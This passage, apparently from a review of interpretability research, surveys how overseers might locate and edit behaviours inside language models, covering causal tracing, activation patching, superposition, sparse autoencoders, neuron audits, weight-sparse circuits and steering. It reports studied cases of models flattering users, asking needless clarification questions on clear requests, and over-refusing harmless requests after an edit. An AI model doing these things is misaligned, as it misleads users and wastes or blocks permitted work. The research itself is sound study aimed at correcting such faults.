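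*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the collapse to overfitting, in which the model fits the edited examples too closely, and reports that a new method keeps the model more stable when it generates answers freely. For now, a company that regularly needs to make corrections would do better to store them as text and retrieve them when needed.

### Editing in an expert's judgement

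Most faults that overseers care about are not wrong facts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to use AlphaEdit to make a model score business proposals as a particular expert would, which is closer to a behaviour than a fact. Nine experts from language research and the IT industry rated proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. For each expert, the researchers edited Llama-3.1-8B using a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background, then counted how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert on new proposals.

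The unedited model matched an average of 16.1 percent of the scores across the nine experts. Putting a few examples in the prompt raised this to 27.1 percent, editing to 29.4 percent and fine-tuning to 33.3 percent. Editing beat fine-tuning for five experts, but always by less than five percentage points, while fine-tuning's largest lead was 26 points, for one expert. Editing also worked very unevenly. At best, it raised agreement on technical validity from 18.2 to 44.5 percent, but agreement on innovativeness only from 1.2 to 6.6 percent.

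Adding the experts' own written criteria to the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't put all of their judgement into words, or that they rationalised their scores afterwards. The editing method may also be part of the cause. AlphaEdit stores a value under the key for a subject, and "how this person judges innovativeness" has no obvious subject. A company that wants its chatbot to flatter less would face the same difficulty.

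The experts were also inconsistent. When they rated some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5 percent of their scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The reported percentages would fit a sample of eight scores, so the figure is very rough. The best result for any of the nine was an edited model that matched an expert's old scores 38.6 percent of the time. If the 37.5 percent figure is close to right, that model agreed with the expert about as often as experts agreed with themselves.

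## Does finding where a behaviour is stored show where to edit it?

ROME rewrites a fact in one layer of a network. Meng and colleagues chose that layer by *causal tracing*, an experiment meant to show where the network retrieves a fact. Causal tracing is a form of *localisation*, the search for the parts of a network that store or cause a behaviour. Much of the hope for internal edits depends on localisation, because overseers who could find the part responsible for a fault would seem to know where to repair it.

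### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing runs a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probabilities in the first two steps come from an example in Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

1. *Clean run.* The model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves its activations. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
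2. *Corrupted run.* The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. *Restored run.* The noise stays, but the experimenter copies the saved activations for one token, in a few neighbouring layers, into the run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information about the answer.

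The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If the restored run gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.462 (an invented figure), the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or one half. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of the effects across the network. The effects in the MLPs, averaged over many facts, were largest in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

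The restored run changes activations to recover an old answer from a damaged input, whereas a ROME edit changes weights to produce a new answer from an undamaged one. The place where restoration brings the answer back may therefore not be where the model stores the fact, or the right place to edit it.

### Do traced layers make better places to edit?

Hase and colleagues tested the inference on GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, using 652 facts from CounterFact that it already completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one, trying nine different layers from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability p of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

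(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

In GPT-J, the size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, meaning that edits tended to succeed slightly less when the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9 could still rewrite them.

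These figures need care because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was therefore between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. Better evidence comes from a larger set of experiments, in which Hase and colleagues also used MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and changed the task to bring it closer to tracing.

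| Task | What the edit should achieve |
|---|---|
| Error injection | The model places the university in Sweden |
| Tracing reversal | The model gives the answer it gave in the corrupted run |
| Fact erasure | "Spain" becomes less likely |
| Fact amplification | "Spain" becomes more likely |
| Fact forcing | The model answers "Spain" even when noise hides the university's name |

Across these tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variation remained. Tracing helped most in fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and goal as tracing but no practical use. Even there, always editing an early to middle layer would have worked better than following the traces. The result for erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most when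 the aim is to remove it.

The finding held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of questions, and other measures of success. It also held when the experimenters located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. Both models are small by current standards, and all the prompts were short English statements.

Tracing may place the same fact at different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. These results don't clearly show which layer to edit if one edit is meant to cover every wording.

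Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that editing places with larger tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found that tracing effects correlated strongly with edit success across the layers of LLaDA (0.98) but much less across those of Dream (0.33). *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the traced layers of a model that handles images and text with editing its last three layers. Editing the traced layers scored less than half a point higher on the three standard measures. On two finer measures, it scored four points higher for generality but more than two points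 lower for specificity.

These newer comparisons mostly concern which layers work well on average, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing result for a particular fact predicts how well an edit to that fact will work. Tracing may therefore help an editor find a region of a model that works well on average, but not decide where to make each edit.

### How can an edit work where the fact isn't stored?

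Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this hypothesis, and they admit it is puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, propose a more specific mechanism. They studied *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

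h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The value of h₁ follows the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ would affect the output but is always zero, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. If the input is 3, an experimenter can patch in the values from a run with input 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 2 in h₁ and by nothing in h₂. Patching along the diagonal adds 1 to each, so the hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had copied h₃. The output changes because the patch turns part of the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂, which is zero in any normal run. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network carries its input along that diagonal.

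The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer to make the model behave as if the two names had come in the opposite order. Patching that direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but patching the whole MLP layer, which includes the direction, slightly strengthened the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the cut shrank to 13.5 percent. Patching a direction in the residual stream instead cut the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse it on average, and still cut it by 127.5 percent after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads do not read.

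Makelov and colleagues showed that, in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to an intervention along one such direction. When they removed the part of each direction that could not affect the output, the interventions had almost no effect. This may explain the result from Hase and colleagues, because a rank-one edit can activate a normally inactive pathway through an MLP layer whether or not the layer stored the fact.

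Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these cases illusions. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, and they attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, since rotating the hidden coordinates turns the diagonal into the unit that determines the output. The distinction is easier to defend in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

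A direction trained to produce an effect may be one that the model hardly uses in normal operation. Checking that the edited activations are of ordinary size would not reveal this, because a patch along one direction never changes the activations by more than the difference between the two natural states it draws on (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026).

### Does a successful edit show where a behaviour lives?

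Researchers often argue in the opposite direction too, taking the expected change in behaviour after an edit as confirmation that they edited the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* The model's attention blocks contain 1,024 heads, units that each gather information from other tokens separately. Following an earlier study, Wang and Veitch used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then steered the model through those heads. This made its answers more truthful and worked far better than steering through 16 random heads.

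The steering vectors came from the same activation statistics used to choose the heads, which gave the chosen heads an advantage. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for any given set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way made the model about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning across all the heads did, but editing the random heads often worked just as well. The researchers then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out in the probing.

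Each edit changed the residual stream only through the chosen head, but its strength depended on the outputs of all the heads in that layer, so it was not strictly confined to one head. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, if five of 24 random places work equally well, success at any of them cannot show that truthfulness is located there.

Researchers can also find convincing evidence of where a behaviour is stored and still gain little control over it. Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a handful of *knowledge neurons* in the MLPs express each fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar, where right and wrong answers are easier to define. The search scores a neuron by raising its activation gradually from zero to its normal value and adding up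 how strongly the answer's probability responds along the way. In the model BERT, it found one neuron for singular determiners such as "this" and another for plural determiners such as "these". The plural neuron came up for every pair of noun and plural determiner the study tested.

Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these", and also of "both" and "several", which weren't used in the search. By the usual standards this is a successful localisation. Yet switching off the neurons reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests on two larger models in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the MLPs store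 patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Whether or not they are right, the practical problem for an overseer is that a neuron can have a measurable, interpretable effect on probabilities without changing more than a few of the model's answers.

Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal traces are a poor guide to where to edit, but they expect editing to improve with a fuller understanding of the network, including its attention heads.

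### When does localisation help?

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best support for that expectation. It distinguishes two stages in recalling a fact. Some MLP layers look the fact up and add it to the representation of the subject. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure effects on the final output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick out the extraction stage. An edit there could block one way of expressing the fact while leaving the model able to express it in other ways.

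One of their tasks was to change which sport a model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in places chosen by output-based methods or at random. They also fine-tuned the whole model. The results are averages over Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

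On multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing, the lookup edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other edits. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after lookup edits. Edits guided by output-based methods were often no better than updating the whole model, which is consistent with Hase and colleagues' findings.

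The advantage did not hold for every task. Most methods performed about equally at reassigning every player of one sport to golf, and the retraining test was informative for only one task. The researchers also had to identify the lookup layers by hand, using a different procedure for facts that do not fall into a few categories. Even so, the experiment shows that localisation can make edits more general and durable when it identifies a stage in the computation and the edit targets that stage.

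In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) audited methods for identifying which weights matter. They used a deliberately crude edit, setting whole rows of weight matrices to zero with no training afterwards. Zeroing a row makes one of the matrix's outputs zero. To make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, they looked for rows that promoted compliance with harmful requests more than with matched harmless ones, and avoided rows important for ordinary language. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

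| Subject of the requests | Chosen rows | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4 | 27.4 |
| Crime | 92.6 | 26.4 |
| Adult content | 49.8 | 4.3 |
| Medical | 76.8 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 56.0 | 0.5 |

Editing random places failed here, although it had worked for Wang and Veitch. Their edits probably worked because they trained each one, and training can make edits work in many places. An editor who zeroes a row chooses only which row to zero, so success is stronger evidence that the row was well chosen.

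Two methods of scoring the rows both produced refusal, but their top-ranked rows overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, so a successful edit does not identify a unique location. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points and raised refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. For medical and legal requests, the editors had to zero up to about a tenth of all rows, and at that level the model could no longer do the mathematics at all.

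The audit also tested the common shortcut of trusting a ranking of components because it comes out the same on different samples of text, and found that it can fail. Ranking rows by their average activity gave almost the same order with 8 samples as with 128 (correlation 0.994). But zeroing the 30 percent of rows ranked least important destroyed the model's ability to predict text, and using the ranking to select rows for refusal cut refusals of hateful requests from 48.8 to 12.4 percent. Eswar and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to test what happens when the rows are removed, even if the ranking is stable.

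### Reading, effect and change

Many of these disagreements arise because "where is it stored?" can mean three things: where a probe can read some information, where intervening on activations affects behaviour, or where changing the weights edits the behaviour well. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) examined all three for agents that waste overseers' time by asking needless questions. In a small simulated workspace, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam would often ask which draft the user meant, even though only one was addressed to Sam. Four of the five model families asked such questions on more than 80 percent of clear requests. A program with access to the correct action labelled the needless questions, and human annotators closely agreed with its labels.

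In those four families, a probe could detect from the activations that the request was clear, even when the model went on to ask for clarification. Changing this information had no effect in either direction on the decision to ask. An overseer could still use the probe for monitoring, but could not learn from it what the model acts on. The obvious repair, teaching the model to recognise clear requests, would have targeted something that already worked.

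The decision itself was easier to control. Zavattari and colleagues found a direction for it in every family, between 55 and 81 percent of the way through the layers. Changing the activations along that direction turned 72 to 100 percent of the needless questions into correct actions, while random directions changed at most one episode in 74. From a controlled result like this, an overseer can infer that intervening there changes the behaviour in the kinds of situation tested. But the model may have other routes to the same behaviour, and the weights in those layers may not be the best ones to edit.

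To test editing the weights, they fine-tuned each model on the corrected actions, either only in the layers where the direction had its effect or without that restriction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted edit met every criterion they had set in advance, while the unrestricted one made the model less willing to ask when a request really was unclear. In three other families, the unrestricted training did better. In the last, Phi-4, the restricted edit passed in some runs and failed in others. A successful edit therefore shows that the change works on that model, as far as the tests go, but gives little evidence about where the behaviour is stored or how to repair another model.

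Before running the edits on new families, Zavattari and colleagues wrote down a geometric rule to predict which models would benefit from the restricted edit. The rule failed on the first new family, and a revised rule also failed. They had located the decision in all five families, but they still had to try both ways of editing the weights to find out which would work.

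## Can one part of a network be changed without disturbing the rest?

Editing part of a network to change one behaviour may also affect others. Zeroing chosen rows of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights made it refuse hateful requests, but also made it much worse at mathematics. How far such damage spreads depends on how the network divides its work. If each neuron had only one function, an editor could change that function without disturbing the rest, but changing a neuron with several functions affects all of them, however carefully the editor chose it.

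### Neurons with several jobs

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, one possible explanation for it. *Polysemanticity* is the observation that many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, but there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, so they overlap slightly.

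Neurons can also be polysemantic when the directions that represent concepts are perpendicular to one another but don't line up with single neurons. An editor could then still change one concept without disturbing the others by working with its direction. Under superposition, even the right direction overlaps with others, so changing one concept can affect others too.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts: flattery, French and poetry. Directions 120 degrees apart keep the concepts as distinct as possible:

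flattery = (1, 0), French = (−0.5, 0.87), poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers detect a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adding the results and treating a negative total as zero. If a text contains only flattery, the total is 1 for flattery and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, so the later layers detect only flattery. If a text contains both flattery and French, the two interfere, and each total is 0.5 instead of 1. But if each concept independently appears in one text in a hundred, two or more appear together in only about 3 texts in 10,000, so the network can represent a third concept with little loss of accuracy.

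Suppose an engineer tries to remove flattery by switching off a neuron. The table gives the readings for flattery, French and poetry, in that order.

| The text contains | Before the edit | First neuron off | Second neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Poetry | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Switching off the first neuron removes flattery completely but also weakens French and poetry by a quarter. Switching off the second leaves flattery untouched but makes French and poetry indistinguishable. The overlap harms the unedited network only in the rare texts where concepts appear together, while the edit does damage in every text that contains French or poetry.

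Superposition can arise naturally in training if the concepts useful to a network are rare in its data, according to a 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic demonstration in which a tiny network had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons.

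### Recovering the separate parts

If a network mixes its concepts, an editor might still be able to unmix them mathematically. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Each d is the direction of one feature in a large dictionary that the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training pushes most strengths to zero. The term e is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activations that the dictionary does not capture.

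A perfect autoencoder would solve the two-neuron problem by learning the three directions. The engineer could then subtract flattery only where it was present, leaving ordinary French texts unchanged. Real autoencoders are imperfect, and many calculate strengths much as the later layers do in the example, from weighted sums with negative totals set to zero. When flattery and French coincided, such an autoencoder would give each a strength of 0.5 and leave half of the activations in the error, e. After flattery was removed, the reading for French should be 1, but it would be 0.75 if the engineer kept the error and 0.5 if she discarded it.

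Editors of real models can also either discard the error or keep it. Discarding it means running the model on the reconstruction, which changes the model's behaviour even before the editor edits any feature. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Keeping the error avoids this loss, but the edit then amounts to steering by an amount that depends on the text, and any flattery the dictionary missed stays in the error, which the editor cannot read.

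Autoencoders have still given researchers features to edit in large models. In 2024 Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and reported that some of them both responded to abstract behaviours and caused them. But these features only approximate the network. Editing would be easier if the network's own neurons already had separate functions.

### Are neurons cleaner than they looked?

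Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argued in October 2026 that the parts of a neural network are mostly separate already. Cammarata had helped discover the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, but *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this circuit was misread, because no later neuron reads out the combination supposedly hidden in it.

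Its main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent had two related functions, and between 2 and 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

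On this account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things first responded to one concept and later to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If a network has too few neurons, a single neuron may cover a broader category, such as all cars, but not unrelated concepts.

If this is right, it helps editors, because related side effects are much easier to anticipate than arbitrary ones. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that is also weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Someone who switched it off would know to check stories about ships. But a related side effect may still be serious. Shapira and colleagues' edit against flattery weakened the model's tendency to give in to a user's opinion, but it also weakened a related tendency, to accept a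 textbook's correction.

The 90 percent figure depends on how much weight the auditor gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis, and there is evidence against it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the neurons of AlexNet, an early image model, gave a less complete and less understandable account of the model than principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. This may not apply to current models. Cammarata reports that architectural improvements alone made 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret in InceptionV1, another old image model.

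Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, highlights another of the essay's claims, that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons the model already had. If so, people could often edit those neurons directly and avoid reconstruction error.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router in each layer sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by just 2.9 percent.

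An editor could not simply delete the other 92 percent of the neurons, because different neurons are strong on different tokens. The result is still encouraging for specificity. Editing a neuron's output vector has little effect where the neuron is weak, so if the neuron is weak in most texts, the edit should have little effect on most texts.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these for the real ones repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The researchers found that most neurons had a single function or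 one that mattered far more than any other, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that such results depend on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. This is reasonable to ask before an edit, because a neuron's description may be accurate on ordinary text but miss what the neuron does with hostile users or in very long conversations, which is where Tay and Bing's Sydney went wrong.

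### Many readable neurons, one behaviour

Even if every neuron had a single function, a behaviour could depend on thousands of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but are still readable.

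This kind of readability is more useful for explaining an answer than for changing it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 adds the name "John" both when the model recalls John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is clear, but weakening it to make the model forget the tool would also remove some of the support for recalling the Gospel's author. The 1 percent figure does not show this overlap, because the neuron adds only one concept each time. The automatic description of what activates the neuron does not show it either, because it does not include John.

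Changing a small group of neurons is sometimes enough to change a model's behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that steering a model through its neurons works about as well as using trained methods. In an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, *Do we need sparsity afterall* found that changing about five neurons in late layers sometimes flipped an answer. Other behaviours were spread across more neurons, and when many neurons were changed together, the combined effect no longer matched the sum of their individual effects. An editor therefore can't predict the effect of a large edit by measuring each neuron separately and adding the results.

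*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended Goodfire's test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token, across all its layers, to hold the rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 percent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many. The number needed rose with model size in every family of dense models, which are models without separate experts.

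| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Despite the study's title, these figures are compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because they measure how many neurons matter to a prediction, and each of the 286,000 could still have only one function. For someone planning an edit, the number of unexplained neurons matters more than their share. If 2 percent of the 286,000 could not be explained, which is the lower end of Cammarata's estimate for a different model, more than 5,700 unexplained neurons would be contributing to a single token. Most of them would probably be unrelated to the behaviour the editor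 wants to change, but she would have to confirm that.

The study also qualifies Goodfire's own figure. Tigges and colleagues left untouched Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's *shared expert*, which processes every token. When its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together. inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether the same is true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

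Even neurons with only one job each would have to share the residual stream. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, for example, has 250,880 neurons, but its residual stream has only 1,536 dimensions. At most 1,536 vectors can be perpendicular to one another in that space, so most of the neurons' outputs must overlap with others. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would add too much noise. If this is right, switching off a neuron with one job should be fairly safe, because it removes only what that neuron added. Writing a new vector into the stream is riskier, because later layers may read part of it as something else.

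### Training a network to have separate parts

Developers could also train a network to have separate parts from the start. Anthropic tried a mild version of this by changing the function that computes neuron activations. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what the neuron does rose from 35 to 60 percent, without a loss in performance. The change may also have made the remaining features harder to find, which would make the side effects of an edit harder to predict.

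In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took a more drastic approach. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few places, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

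The researchers then looked for *circuits*, the smallest parts of a model that could perform a given task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an automatic procedure removed as many components as it could while keeping the model accurate. The procedure removed a component by fixing that component's activation at its average over ordinary training text. Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

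One circuit, with 12 components and 9 connections, closes a string of text with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early in the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and a second indicates its type, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Someone who understands this circuit can predict that reversing the sign of the second neuron would make the model close strings with the wrong mark.

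Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by freezing parts of the model at their average values. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit. Together these results show that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task, which is much stronger evidence than a successful edit alone. However, freezing components at their average is a lenient test, and the researchers found it much harder to keep a circuit working when they replaced the activations outside it with other values from ordinary text.

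Deleting a circuit shows the effect on its own task, but specificity depends on the effect on everything else the network does. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. The other 32 could carry side effects, but an editor could inspect them one by one, which would be infeasible in a dense model. Inspection is harder in a circuit that counts nested brackets, where six components have 283 connections and components that the researchers left out of their simplified account add another 1,217. Some components also have more than one function, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

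The bracket circuit gave the best evidence that understanding a mechanism helps people predict behaviour. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested the complete model, it made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Their prediction was based on the model's internals, but it concerned unusual inputs rather than edits.

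Weight-sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and scattered zeros save them little work. For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most advanced systems.

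Removing weights from a trained model would take much less computation, but it doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned an image model after training and found that its weights became more modular but its circuits did not shrink. At equal accuracy in reproducing the model's behaviour, the circuits included 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more of the network than before pruning.

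Gao and colleagues propose another way to help with ordinary models. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's component for quotation type and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests measured the probability of the intended token, so they are evidence of efficacy but not of specificity. Gao and colleagues suggest building a readable sparse counterpart for one narrow but important behaviour of a large model, such as refusal or deception. This would require far fewer resources than rebuilding the whole model in sparse form.

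## How predictable is steering a model's activations?

Building a sparse counterpart for every behaviour would take a lot of work, and most researchers who want to change an ordinary model's behaviour while it runs use steering instead. They compute a vector from example texts and choose how strongly to apply it to the model's activations. Switching the vector off immediately restores the original model, but it is much harder to predict what the model will do while the vector is on.

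### Making the vector

The usual recipe compares two sets of examples. The researcher runs the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Adding αv to the residual stream at each token, x ← x + αv, should strengthen the trait if α is positive and weaken it if α is negative.

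Suppose only two numbers in the stream matter, one that rises with flattery and one that rises with the length of the answer. If flattering answers average (3, 2) and plain answers average (1, 1), the difference is v = (2, 1). Subtracting v should make the chatbot flatter less, but it will also shorten its answers, because the flattering examples happened to be longer and v includes every average difference between the two sets. Researchers therefore try to match the examples in every respect except the trait, which is hard for something like flattery.

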